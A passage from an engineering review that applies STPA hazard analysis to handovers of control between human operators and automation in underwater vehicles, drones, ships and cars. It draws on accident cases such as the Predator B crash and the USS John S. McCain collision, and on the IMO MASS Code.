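An operator who knows exactly where the net is can still take over at a bad moment or fail to take over at all. To find these cases, the analyst treats the mode-change command as a control action and looks for contexts in which giving or withholding it leads to a hazard.

### The command to change mode

In the underwater example, the operator gives the command "switch to manual" by taking the joystick during net following. Three of STPA's four types of unsafe control action apply to this command. The duration type (stopped too soon or applied too long) does not, because it describes continuous commands such as braking, which work only while the controller keeps giving them. A switch to manual is a discrete command that takes effect at one instant, so there is nothing to stop or prolong. If the vehicle stays in manual too long, the problem is that the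 command to return to position holding came late or never.

If the operator must hold a button down for a second but lets go too soon, the software never receives the command, so the case belongs under "not given".

| Type | Unsafe control action | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not switch to manual when a thruster has jammed and the vehicle is drifting toward the net | Too close to the net |
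| Given | The operator switches to manual when net following is working and nobody is ready to steer | Too close to the net |
| Given | The operator switches to manual when the tether is about to catch on a rope and needs the operator's full attention | Tether catches |
| Too early | The operator switches to manual before the camera or the sonar shows how far away the net is | Too close to the net |
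| Too late | The operator switches to manual when the vehicle is already too close for full thrust to stop it in time | Too close to the net |
| Out of order | In a planned takeover, the operator switches to manual before the software has backed the vehicle away from the net | Too close to the net |

Designers often treat manual control as the safe state to return to, and the two "given" rows are a reason to doubt that.

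An analyst can turn a "given" row into a guard on the transition, so that the mode changes only in a safe context. *Safe Transitions From Automated to Manual Driving Using Driver Controllability Estimation* (2015) makes such a guard precise for cars. It defines a set *D* of vehicle states that a particular driver can handle, where a state might combine speed, position and direction of travel. The method then uses a model of the car to predict which states it could reach, and checks that the state *x*(*t*) starts and stays in *D*.

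The software estimates *D* from the driver's normal manual driving and keeps updating it. This allows for differences between drivers, but a set learned while a driver is already driving may be too generous when that driver has just looked up from a phone.

### Triggering events

A mode change often starts with an event that the state-transition diagram doesn't show. When a thruster jams, the software has to detect the jam and sound the alarm, and the operator has to react. The arrow from net following to manual shows only the last event, "operator takes the joystick". An analyst who reads only this label will miss the ways the earlier events can fail to produce it.

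If the software doesn't detect the jam, the operator may switch too late or not at all. The opposite error is a false alarm. Seaweed might briefly slow a thruster and set off the alarm, and the operator might then take over from software that was working well.

Two events can also arrive almost together. Suppose the operator selects position holding just as the position estimate fails. The transition rule gives a next mode for each event alone, so the sequence of modes depends on which event the software handles first. If it handles the failure first, the vehicle enters fallback and the request has no effect. Otherwise, the vehicle enters position holding and drops into fallback a moment later, by which time the operator may have seen "position holding" on the display and looked away.

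### Requested, accepted and completed

A state-transition diagram shows a mode change as a single arrow, but a handover has at least three moments. One party requests the change, the other accepts it, and the change is complete when the vehicle responds only to the party taking control. A design can go wrong by treating one of these moments as another.

Let *t*(release) be the time at which the old holder stops controlling the vehicle, and *t*(take) the time at which the new holder starts.

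- If *t*(take) is later, nobody is in control for *t*(take) − *t*(release). This is a gap.
- If *t*(release) is later, both are in control for *t*(release) − *t*(take). This is an overlap.

If the software treats its request for a handover as a completed handover, nobody steers the vehicle until the operator takes over. Suppose the software stops steering when it sounds the alarm, and the operator starts five seconds later. The drifting vehicle with the jammed thruster would reach the net in that time.

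An overlap occurs if the software keeps steering after the operator has started to steer. The operator might reverse to free the tether from a rope while the software pushes forward to restore its set distance from the net. The vehicle would hardly move, and the operator could mistake this for a thruster failure. The overlap would be harmless if the software always gave the joystick priority, starting with the stick's first movement.

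### A handshake with a timeout

Engineers can limit both problems with a handshake, an exchange in which the old holder keeps its responsibilities until the new holder has accepted them. This is how it could work when the software asks the operator to take over:

| Stage | What happens | Who must keep the vehicle off the net |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The software sounds an alarm, gives the reason and starts a timer | Controller |
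| Acceptance | The operator checks the distance to the net and holds down a button | Controller |
| Completion | In one step, the software stops steering and connects the joystick to the thrusters; the display then shows "manual" | Operator |
| Timeout | The timer runs out before the operator accepts, and the vehicle enters fallback | Controller |

The software waits for the operator to accept control before handing it over, so there is no gap in which neither is in control. It then switches the commands over in a single step, so the two never control the system at the same time. A timeout keeps the software from waiting indefinitely if the operator has left the room.

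The timer has to run out while there is still time for the fallback to work:

*T* + *t*(fallback) < *t*(usable)

Here *T* is the length of the timeout, *t*(fallback) is how long the fallback needs to take effect, and *t*(usable) is how long the software can keep steering safely after its request. Suppose fish are gathering in front of the sensors, and the software predicts that its position estimate will stay usable for another ten seconds. If the fallback needs two seconds, the timeout must be shorter than eight seconds. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took about 26 seconds to resume control, so a designer should expect some operators to miss an eight-second limit. The fallback therefore has to be a mode that the vehicle can safely enter often.

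The handshake also works only if the old holder can keep control while waiting for the new one to accept. With a jammed thruster, the net-following software can't steer, so leaving it in charge until the operator accepts would create a gap that the table above doesn't show. The vehicle should switch immediately to a fallback that works with the remaining thrusters, then start the handshake from that fallback.

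An operator who sees the vehicle about to hit the net can't wait for an exchange of messages before taking control. Designers can let the operator take control without the software's agreement, while still requiring the operator to agree before the software hands control over. However, this also makes it possible for the operator to take control by accident.

A lost message can also make a change of mode unsafe. If the operator accepts control and the software switches to manual, but the confirmation never arrives, the operator may keep waiting while the vehicle drifts. Adding more confirmations doesn't solve this, because the last one can always be lost. A safer rule is for the operator to start steering after accepting, without waiting for the confirmation. The operator and the software may briefly steer at the same time, but the joystick takes priority.

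"The operator does not accept in time" is a new event, so it needs its own row in the transition rule, and the analyst has to check the mode changes it triggers.

### A lock and a sensor

In *Safe Transitions Between a Driver and an Automated Driving System*, Johansson, Nilsson and Larsson (2017) analyzed handovers in an SAE level 4 car, which can drive itself under set conditions and reach a safe stop without the driver's help. They name three risks: unfair transition, mode confusion and getting stuck in transition. In terms of the handshake, an unfair transition would be a change that goes through although the new holder never properly accepted it. Getting stuck in transition would mean that the car and driver had started a change they could neither complete nor cancel.

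The study then identifies which parts of the interface must be dependable enough to control these risks. In its example, safety requirements on the sensor and lock of a control were sufficient, and the displays needed none.

A lever with two positions, "driver" and "car", shows why this could work. The lock holds the lever until the car is ready to change modes, and the sensor reports the lever's position to the software. If both work, the car can't give up control unless the driver moves the lever, and the lever's position shows who is driving even if the screen is blank. The lane-centering systems that a small turn of the wheel could switch off had no such lock.

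The two designs have different problems, so this result need not conflict with the emphasis on mode displays in the underwater example. A level 4 car can keep driving or stop instead of handing over control, but an underwater vehicle with failing sensors may not be able to wait. A driver taking over also needs to know about the traffic, and a lever shows only who is in control.

The requirements also depend on how many driver errors the analyst assumes. Johansson and colleagues allow for one, two or more. A driver who moves the lever by accident makes one error, and failing to notice is a second. A design that is safe after the first error may not be safe after both. The study is part of the Swedish project ESPLANADE (2020), which developed its methods on trucks driving between terminals and a highway pilot for passenger cars.

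### Three possible controllers

Two controllers can hand a responsibility only to each other, but with three, a handover can go in six directions, and the controller not involved still has to know the outcome. Otherwise it may send its next message or command to the wrong controller.

*A framework to identify failure scenarios in the control mode transition process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for autonomous ships that have seafarers on board and three possible controllers. Its three-phase framework combines STPA, state machines (the formal version of state-transition diagrams) and sequentially timed events plotting (STEP). A STEP diagram shows each party's actions in a separate row along a time axis.

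A STEP diagram has a time axis, which a state-transition diagram lacks. For the underwater handover, it would show when the request, the acceptance and the first movement of the joystick each occurred. A gap would appear as a period when neither the operator's row nor the software's row contained any steering.

Yang and colleagues conclude from a case study that such a framework is needed to understand what triggers a mode change, how the change proceeds and how it may fail, and to refine the safety constraints. Like the 2020 ROV study, theirs covers only one case, so it can't show how much its addition, the timed plot, improves the analysis. Yang and colleagues expect the failure scenarios to help generate tests. For example, a tester could have the operator accept at the moment the timer runs out.

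### The Predator B crash near Nogales

Two accidents provide a partial test of the table. Both began with a transfer between human stations, so they show how a transfer can go wrong but reveal less about transfers between an operator and an autonomous controller. It is also easier to find the right row after an accident than to write it beforehand.

On April 25, 2006, an unmanned Predator B aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, but injured nobody. US Customs and Border Protection used the aircraft to patrol the southern border.

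The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) explains that the ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Both had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the flying console, the lever's middle position shut off fuel to the engine. On the camera console, the lever was usually in the middle position, which locked the camera's iris.

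When the pilot's screen froze, he decided to fly from the camera console. The checklist called for him to match the camera console's levers to those of the old console before switching. He was in a hurry and didn't use the checklist. He checked two of its five items, the ignition and the stability system, but not the levers. Control passed to the camera console at 03:32:57. Within a second the flight data showed the lever in the stop position, and three seconds later an engine-out warning appeared.

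This belongs in the "out of order" row, because the transfer came before the step that would have made it safe. An analyst could also file it under "given", with the lever's position as the context. Either way, the constraint is that control must not pass to a console whose levers don't match. The pilot's experience made the error easier to miss, because he had 519 hours on the Predator A, which has no such lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B.

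A second mode change made things worse. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The alarm used the same tone for every warning, and a technician assumed that it meant a lost satellite link. They shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure, in which it climbs and flies a preset route by itself. This handover to an autonomous controller fits the "given" row because the procedure needed a running engine, and the engine was off. The aircraft had also shut down its satellite equipment to save the battery, and its automatic ignition could not work without that equipment.

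The NTSB attributed the crash to the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and to the absence of an instructor who should have been in the ground station. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) also recommends design changes, including ways to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns and to restart the engine without line-of-sight control during the lost-link procedure.

### The USS John S. McCain collision

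On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the busy Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured in the collision. The helmsman had been controlling both steering and thrust when the captain ordered the crew to move thrust control to the lee helm, a neighboring station. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a crew member unintentionally transferred steering there too. The helmsman reported a loss of steering, although the steering worked throughout.

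Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) gives a timeline of what followed. In the table, the station for 05:21 comes from the NTSB's account.

| Time | Event | Station with steering |
|---|---|---|
| About 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering; the ship is turning left | Lee helm |
| About 05:23 | An emergency station at the stern, aft steering, has control | Aft steering |
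| About 05:23:15 | The helmsman takes steering back | Helm |
| Shortly after 05:23:25 | Aft steering takes control again, and the rudder moves 33° to the left | Aft steering |
| 05:23:58 | The ships collide | |

The unintended transfer belongs in the "given" row because steering passed to the lee helm when nobody there was ready to steer. In engineering terms, one station always had control. But the person at the lee helm didn't know they had it, so the ship turned as if no station did.

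The ship's steering was in "backup manual" mode, in which any station could take control without the agreement of the station that had it. The US Navy's report, quoted by Paradies (2017), describes this as an "offer of control" at all the other stations. A handshake needs a request and then an acceptance. Here the request was always open, so a single action at another station completed the change. Soule, in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, explains that in the computer-assisted modes two people at different stations had to act. The captain preferred backup manual because he thought it gave a more direct connection to the steering, and other captains had told him they preferred it too.

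Two further errors fit other rows. An emergency button would have restored control of the steering, and according to the NTSB findings reprinted in PassageMaker, pressing it would probably have prevented the collision. Nobody at the helm pressed it, which fits the "not given" row. According to Soule, the helmsman thought the button would send control to aft steering, and the officer in charge of the watch skipped that step because she believed the system was already in backup manual. It was not in that mode by then, so her error was mode confusion.

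The last transfer resembles the one at Nogales. According to the US Navy's report, which Paradies also quotes on this point, the helmsman in aft steering took control without checking the console's rudder setting, which was 33° to the left. If so, the transfer belongs in the "out of order" row, because nobody had first matched the new station's setting to the ship's needs. The Singapore investigators describe the same rudder movement as a deliberate steering test, which would make it an unsafe steering command, not an unsafe transfer.

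The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. The exception is important because a failed station may be unable to confirm a transfer. At Nogales, the console in control had frozen, and the pilot might have been unable to switch if both consoles had been required to confirm the transfer.

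## Studies of ships

All the stations that could steer the USS John S. McCain were on board. On an autonomous cargo ship, control can also pass to a remote operator on shore or to software, and some of these ships sail without a crew. The rules for dividing control among the crew, remote operators and software are new, and most of the hazard analyses predate them.

### What the maritime code requires

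IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the full text of the MASS Code, which covers cargo ships and the remote operations centers that control them. The Code uses the term "agent" for any human or software that performs or supervises control actions, which is close to STPA's "controller".

| Party | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Master | Stays responsible for the ship in every mode; approves each voyage plan before the software uses it |
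| Crew on board | Can interpret, supervise and override the software; have extra training in the ship's autonomous systems |
| Remote operator | Has the same powers as the crew; is at least as qualified as a seafarer; takes on no task that is unsafe to do from shore |
| Software | Works only in the conditions it was designed for, and detects when it is outside them |

Only one master can be responsible at a time, although several may take turns during a voyage. The master may work from shore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Taken literally, this means a crewless ship needs a master on board as soon as a technician boards it. The technician's boarding would then be an event in the state-transition diagram and a handover of command. The rule is harder to apply to survivors picked up at sea. Another chapter calls for a way for them to talk to the remote operations center, which suggests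 that the drafters expected some of these ships to have no master on board.

The rules for transferring control between locations address both timing faults in a handover. Only one location can exercise control at a time, which rules out an overlap, and the ship must not lose control during the transfer, which rules out a gap. Displays on the ship and in the center must also show which location has control. Such displays might have helped on the John S. McCain, where the person at the lee helm did not know that steering had moved there. But if software hands the steering to an officer on the ship's own bridge, the location may not change. For those handovers, designers have to rely on the Code's more general requirements, such as a written procedure for each change of mode.

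The Code requires crew and remote operators to "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software, and to have "ample time" to understand the situation first. Both requirements can be met only if the software gives enough warning, which is also Rødseth and Wennersberg's timing condition. The Code doesn't define "ample", so each ship's designers must work out the times and persuade the flag state to accept them.

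The record that accompanies a ship's safety certificate includes something close to an allocation table. For each phase of the voyage, it lists the ship's functions and the modes in which each can operate. For each mode, it gives the agent that performs the function, the agent that supervises it, and their locations. Listing the supervisor separately is useful because it shows when a person on shore is supposed to be watching software on the ship.

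The record lists fallback states in a different table, which has columns for each state's triggers and the planned response, but none for who is in charge. An analyst who relied on these two tables could miss a gap like the one in the fish-farm example, where nobody was responsible for keeping the vehicle off the net in fallback. The Code also requires a separate summary of how tasks are divided in abnormal and emergency situations, which is the place to name who holds each responsibility in fallback.

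Applicants must assess the risks of their design but can choose the method. A footnote lists the STPA handbook as one of several references.

The Code is still voluntary in late 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the committee's December 2026 session was to re-establish a working group to plan an "experience-building phase". IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on January 1, 2032. Its road map includes several years of collecting and analyzing data, so problems found in real mode changes could still affect the binding rules.

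### Comparing modes side by side

The Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships defined six types of autonomous ship. Two have a bridge that is always crewed, and the other four operate without people for all or part of the time. In *Comparison of Hazardous Scenarios for Different Ship Autonomy Types*, Kim, Haugen and colleagues (2019) carried out a separate STPA for each type and compared the scenarios that could lead to hazards. They wanted to help people choose between the types by showing which scenarios come with each.

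One type of ship can have more than one operating mode, however. If the bridge is uncrewed for only part of the voyage, the crew must give up control when they leave and take it back when they return. An analyst comparing types of ship could easily overlook these handovers because both happen within one type.

*Risk Performance Analysis on Navigation of MASS via a Hybrid Framework* (2024) compares three modes of the same ship: manual control by the crew, remote control and autonomous control. The researchers drew a control structure with 18 control actions and 23 feedback signals, then used STPA to identify factors that influence the risk in each mode.

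STPA doesn't estimate how large a risk is, so they added a hidden Markov model. This is a statistical model for something that changes over time and that nobody can measure directly. Here the hidden quantity is the ship's level of risk, which has four possible values. The observations are the factors that STPA identified. The model has three sets of probabilities:

- π*ᵢ* is the probability that the ship starts at risk level *i*.
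- *aᵢⱼ* is the probability that a ship at risk level *i* will be at level *j* at the next time step.
- *bᵢₖ* is the probability of observing condition *k* when the risk is at level *i*.

For example, if heavy traffic is more common at high risk levels than at low ones, several consecutive readings of heavy traffic will raise the estimated risk.

The researchers based the probabilities on expert judgments and ran simulations with sensor data from conventional ships in coastal waters. In the same scenario, the estimated risk differed between the three modes. Traffic complexity, traffic density and current had the most influence, so the researchers recommend choosing the mode according to how these conditions change.

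Conventional ships don't sail under remote or autonomous control, so their data can't show how well those modes would have worked. The differences between the modes depend heavily on the experts' beliefs about each mode. The simulations support the claim that the best mode might change during a voyage, but they are weaker evidence that it does change.

The transitions in this model are also between levels of risk, not between control modes. The model can indicate that manual control has become less risky than autonomous control, but not how risky the changeover would be. The ship in this study has a small crew on board that is normally inactive and takes control only in situations such as berthing or an emergency. If traffic suddenly got worse, the crew might need several minutes to understand the situation, and by then the recommendation could be out of date.

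### Analyzing the switch during departure

Leaving port is a good test of mode changes because the ship's situation changes quickly. *System Theoretic Process Analysis Based Safety On Different Autonomy Levels* (2024) covers both operating in a control mode and switching to one. Researchers in SEAMLESS, an EU-funded project, applied STPA to an autonomous ship designed for short sea voyages. They examined three phases: unmooring, when the ship releases its lines; unberthing, when it moves away from the quay; and departure from the port. They compared the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios to see whether some modes were safer than others in each phase, and made recommendations based on the results.

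An invented example shows why the handover from operator to software needs its own analysis. A remote operator orders the release of the mooring lines, then hands control to software that always starts with the ship's status set to unmoored. But one line has snagged on the quay. When the software applies thrust, the line snaps or pulls the ship against the quay.

An analyst studying remote control might find no problem here, because the operator could see the line on a camera and wait. An analyst studying autonomous control might also find none if they assumed that this mode always starts with the lines released. Switching too soon causes the hazard and belongs in the "out of order" row of the table for mode-change commands.

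Another SEAMLESS analysis covers the opposite operation, mooring. Sumon's *Safety Analysis of an Autonomous Mooring System Using STPA* describes robotic arms that place a ship's lines on bollards, the posts on a quay. It lists 16 unsafe control actions. Three involve the remote operations center's command to start mooring, four involve the command to carry it out, and nine involve the mooring system itself. In one of the nine, the system tries to fasten a line before it has found the right bollard.

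Sumon lists 64 loss scenarios, an average of exactly four for each unsafe control action. The worked example also has four, one for each of these parts of the control loop: the controller's behavior, the path that carries its command, the process it controls and the path that carries feedback. The total therefore probably reflects how the analyst applied the method more than how dangerous the mooring system is. Comparing two modes by their number of scenarios would have the same problem.

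An operator may try to change modes and fail. *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions* (Hasbullah and Theotokatos, 2025) analyzes a simplified, remotely operated ship with a human operator, an interface and an autonomous control system. It lists 16 unsafe control actions. In one, the operator can't override the software because of interface restrictions, and the ship hits an object.

This is a useful hazard to identify, but the entry combines an unsafe control action with its cause, which Leveson and Thomas advise against. A better entry would be "the operator does not override the software when the ship is on course to hit an object". The restricted interface could explain this, but the operator might also have failed to notice the object, or might think the software is already turning the ship. An analyst who wrote the interface into the entry would be less likely to look for the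 other causes. Hasbullah and Theotokatos also acknowledge that they relied on secondary data, which may limit how well their results apply to real operations.

### Ships in a degraded state

An operator's work can change even when the ship's official mode does not. The MASS Code distinguishes a function's operational design domain, the conditions in which that function can work safely, from the ship's operational envelope, the conditions that the whole ship can handle. This distinction leads to several possible states.

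| State | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Normal, nothing degraded | Each function is within its design domain, and the ship is within its envelope |
| Degraded | A function is outside its design domain, but the ship is still within its envelope |
| Fallback | The ship can't stay within its envelope and has entered a planned state |
| Unsafe | The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state, or has exceeded its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident |

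The Code counts a degraded state as part of normal operation because the ship can still sail safely. *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025), by researchers at two South Korean maritime institutes, examines what could go wrong in that state. They used STPA to study the interactions between the ship, the remote operations center and the remote operators, based on a draft of the Code. The main risk factors they found were:

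- loss of awareness of the situation
- one party having information that another lacks
- commands that arrive late
- systems that fail to coordinate with each other.

They used these results to write safety constraints and practical guidelines, including for how remote operators and masters should intervene.

Suppose fog makes the ship's cameras useless, but the radar still works. The ship continues at a lower speed, and the remote operator must identify small boats that the software can no longer recognize. A spare camera would not help, because the fog would affect it too. The Korean researchers similarly warn that backup equipment may not be enough when one cause can disable several systems.

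In this example, responsibility for identifying small boats has passed from the software to the operator. Under the definition used in an allocation table, this handover puts the ship in a new operating mode, even if the operator's screen still shows "autonomous". A diagram with only one box for autonomous control does not show this change. It needs a second box, with "cameras can no longer identify small boats" as the event that leads to it.

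The Code calls for an alert if a critical system leaves its design domain or is about to, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences. "Camera visibility low" would be a poor alert because the operator would have to work out which responsibility had passed to them. "Software cannot identify small boats: operator must keep watch" would be much clearer. The operator would also need a way to keep watch, perhaps by asking someone on board or slowing the ship until its radar is sufficient. If neither would work, the ship should not treat this as a degraded state in which it can safely continue.

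### Adding fault trees

*A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Voutzoulidis and Tigkas, 2026) combines STPA with fault tree analysis. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An "and" gate means all the failures below it must occur, and an "or" gate means any one of them is enough. The smallest combinations that can cause the accident are called minimal cut sets.

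Other researchers have typically done one analysis first and fed its results into the other. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas develop both together from a shared description of the ship, so that an analyst can trace an unsafe control action to the failures in the tree. They tested the framework in heavy North Sea traffic on a short-sea freight vessel at IMO's third degree of autonomy, which means remote operation without seafarers on board.

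One study identified five main pathways to an accident. Four involve poor perception, disrupted communication, maneuvers that don't go as planned, and incorrect assessments of collision risk. The fifth, conflicts in coordinating authority, is the most relevant to shared control. For example, a remote operator could order a turn to port while the software is turning the ship to starboard.

Fault trees can help designers decide which hazards to deal with first, but only if the designers have suitable failure data and know whether the failures are independent. Suppose a collision requires both the software and the remote operator to fail to respond, and each fails on one occasion in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen together on one occasion in a million. But if a single fault stops both from responding on one occasion in 10,000, a double failure is about 100 times as likely.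 Voutzoulidis and Tigkas include such shared causes in the structure of both analyses but do not require an explicit probability model for them.

An ordinary fault tree is also limited for analyzing handovers because it ignores the order of events, so it doesn't distinguish a gap in control from an overlap. The analyst has to describe these as separate events or use a method that includes time.

### What side-by-side comparisons miss

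These studies deal with mode changes in different ways.

| Study | What it examines | Treatment of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Six types of autonomous ship | Compares the types side by side |
| *Risk Performance Analysis on Navigation of MASS via a Hybrid Framework* | Manual, remote and autonomous control | Compares the modes to help choose between them |
| *System Theoretic Process Analysis Based Safety On Different Autonomy Levels* | Control modes in three phases of leaving port | Analyzes the switch as well as the modes |
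| Hasbullah and Theotokatos | Remote operation of a ship with autonomous functions | Includes a failed attempt to take over |
| *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* | A ship in a degraded state | Examines how people intervene |
| Voutzoulidis and Tigkas | An uncrewed ship under remote operation | Includes conflicts over authority |

Of these six, only the SEAMLESS study of leaving port sets out to analyze switching between modes as a source of hazards. The 2024 framework by Yang, Zhou and colleagues also does this for ships, and the 2020 study by Yang, Utne and colleagues does so for an underwater vehicle.

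An analyst who compares manual, remote and autonomous control side by side examines three modes, but there are six possible changes between them. Each change can have hazards that neither mode has by itself, such as the snagged mooring line. Comparing the modes this way may also make frequent changes look better than they are.

Let *r*(old) and *r*(new) be the risk per minute in the ship's current mode and in the alternative, and let *T* be the number of minutes that the ship would stay in the new mode. If *c* is the total risk added by the mode changes themselves, switching reduces the overall risk only if

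(*r*(old) − *r*(new)) × *T* > *c*

Suppose the risk is five units per minute under remote control and three under autonomous control. Switching to autonomous control for ten minutes and then back would avoid 20 units of risk. If each switch adds 12 units, the two switches add 24, so the ship should stay under remote control. Switching would reduce the total risk only if the ship could stay under autonomous control for more than 12 minutes.

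These figures are invented, and *c* would be hard to measure. A side-by-side comparison estimates *r*(old) and *r*(new) at best, which amounts to assuming that *c* is zero. A rule that always selects the mode with the lowest current risk could then switch back and forth whenever the traffic changed, giving the operator a new handover each time.

### Is one mode always the safest?

Some evidence supports preferring a mode in which people can supervise the software or take over from it. *Safety Analysis of the Navigation System of Autonomous Ships* (Pikouni, 2020), a student dissertation, concludes that a fully autonomous ship is likely to have a higher failure rate than one whose level of autonomy can change under the supervision or remote control of a shore center. The center provides an additional safeguard if the software fails. IMO evidently shares this preference to some extent, because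 the MASS Code requires human oversight in every mode.

But Pikouni also points out that a shore center introduces hazards, including human error. Remote control depends on the communication link, and disrupted communication is one of Voutzoulidis and Tigkas's five accident pathways. Under autonomous control, a ship can keep steering when the link fails, but it relies more on the software's perception, which is another of the five. Neither mode therefore seems likely to be safer in all conditions. Autonomous control may be safer for a ship in open water with a poor satellite connection, and human control may be safer for one leaving a crowded harbor with a good connection.

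The simulations of manual, remote and autonomous control support choosing a mode to suit the conditions, but they rely on expert judgments. A convincing comparison of the modes would need data from similar ships in similar conditions, including what happened when they changed modes. IMO's planned data collection could provide these data if ships record failed and delayed handovers as well as accidents.

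Until then, the case for using different modes in different phases is stronger than that for using one mode throughout, provided the ship does not change modes too often. Designers can also choose where the changes happen. For example, a remote operator could keep control until the ship is clear of the harbor and hand over to the software in open water, where either would have time to correct a mistake.

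## Studies of cars, trains and AI systems

In a car with lane centering, the driver and the software can turn the steering wheel at the same time, whereas on a ship in open water, one party may steer for hours before the other takes over. Analysts studying the car have to decide how to draw two controllers that act together before they can examine what happens when one of them stops steering.

### Where the driver belongs in the control structure

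STPA analyses of cars typically put the driver at the top, as the controller with the most authority, then the automation, then the vehicle. The driver switches the automation on, can override it and, at the lower levels of automation, remains responsible for safety. France kept the driver at the top when she extended STPA for human controllers. This layout suits questions about the driver as a supervisor, such as what the driver believes the automation is doing and when they would step in.

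Monkhouse and Ward (2024), in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, accept this layout for supervising systems such as an industrial plant. They argue that cars need a different one because the driver is "integral to vehicle control". Some lane-keeping systems push on the steering wheel while the driver is holding it. In some steer-by-wire designs, which send steering commands electronically, the software mixes the driver's input with its own. In both cases the driver is steering as well as supervising.

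Monkhouse (2022) raises another objection in her doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*. She suggests that when a diagram places the human above the machine, analysts tend to assume that the two take turns. They would then look for hazards at the moment of handover and could miss those that arise while both are steering. She bases this on how analysts usually draw their diagrams, and did not test whether the layout makes them miss hazards.

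Monkhouse uses John Michon's 1985 model, which divides driving into three levels: strategy (choosing a route), maneuvering (negotiating a junction, choosing a speed) and control (small corrections to steering and speed). A driver can supervise at one level while acting at another. With lane centering on, the software makes the small corrections, but the driver still decides whether to overtake.

The two sides are fairly close, since a car diagram could, like the airliner diagram, put the driver above the automation and add an arrow from the driver straight to the steering. A model built around tasks also shows which driving tasks the driver is carrying out, which that arrow doesn't.

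### A model built around driving tasks

Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, began with a car-industry diagram from the 1990s. It assumes that the driver is always part of the control loop and always aware of the road. The industry's standard way of rating risk relies on a similar assumption:

*R* = *F*(*f*, *C*, *S*)

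The risk *R* depends on how often a hazardous event occurs (*f*), how well the people involved could control the situation (*C*) and how severe the harm would be (*S*). If a driver would probably notice a fault and brake in time, the design gets a lower risk rating. That rating could be too low if automation makes drivers less attentive.

The researchers first tried splitting the driver's box into a human half and a machine half. This complicated the diagram but drew their attention to how differently the human and the machine perceive the same road. They then rebuilt the model around Michon's three levels and added a step for updating each party's expectations when they don't match what that party senses.

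In her thesis, Monkhouse redraws this model as an STPA control structure and pairs it with a table of driving tasks. For each task, the analyst states who does it, who monitors it and who keeps the vehicle safe. Each can be the driver, the automation or both. This is more detailed than an allocation table that names one controller per cell, because it has separate entries for the software steering and the driver monitoring. But the table describes a driving feature only while it is switched on, so an analyst would need a version for each operating mode.

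### Four case studies

Monkhouse applied the model to systems at four levels of automation.

| System | SAE level | What the case brought out |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | The software may have only radar data about other cars, while the driver also has visual cues |
| Highway Assist, from Alfa Romeo | 2 | The driver and the software can steer against each other |
| Automated lane keeping, as defined in a regulation | 3 | The software can ask the driver to take over too late, or let go too soon |
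| Selenium, from the self-driving company Oxbotica | 4 | Engineers disagreed about who held which responsibility |

Highway Assist steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver keeps a light hand on the wheel and watches for obstacles and closed lanes. Monkhouse listed 18 unsafe control actions for two commands, steering and slowing down. In one, the software steers toward the center of the lane while the driver is steering around an object. She found it by pairing two tasks that use the same steering command, staying in the lane and avoiding obstacles.

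Some of Monkhouse's loss scenarios involve no fault. In one, the driver sees an object far ahead, feels the steering wheel move, and assumes the software has also detected the object and is steering around it, when it is only centering the car. In another, the driver nudges the wheel by accident, and the software treats this as an override and switches off. Monkhouse proposes specifying how strongly and for how long a driver must steer to cancel the system, and making it obvious at all times whether the software is steering.

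The lane-keeping regulation has at least five clauses on whether the driver is available and aware, and 19 on the transition of control. Monkhouse concentrates on the timing of that transition. A takeover that is easy on a quiet, straight road may be much harder on a busy, narrow one, so she proposes that the software allow more time when it detects difficult conditions. Its messages should also tell the driver what to do next.

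For Selenium, Monkhouse held a workshop with Oxbotica's engineers. It was too short to try the full method, but the engineers filled in the responsibility table, and their answers differed. She couldn't tell whether the method was unreliable or the engineers knew different things about the system. In either case, the disagreement is worth finding early, because if the people who build a vehicle can't agree on who is monitoring a task, its users may not know either.

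Monkhouse also wanted to show that her method finds hazards other analyses miss. She planned to compare her Highway Assist results with an earlier analysis of lane centering by Becker and colleagues, but that analysis covered only malfunctioning electronics, so the comparison wasn't fair. She noticed that it left out loss of vehicle stability as a hazard. Her own model couldn't show in detail how the steering, brakes and drive system coordinate to turn a car. She calls the evaluation of the method "somewhat inconclusive". The case studies show that analysts can use a task-based model for very different cars, but they don't establish that it works better than a model with the driver at the top.

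Monkhouse describes modes in words rather than in a state-transition diagram, starting from use cases that cover normal operation, alternatives and failures. The Swedish study of handovers in a level 4 car examined the transition itself more closely.

### Remote drivers

Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, used STPA on a level 4 self-driving vehicle whose control structure included a remote driver. They examined one hazard, getting too close to a pedestrian, which could happen if the vehicle failed to stop for someone in its lane or left the lane toward someone nearby. They derived 14 unsafe control actions from the planned path, the control commands and the remote driver's commands.

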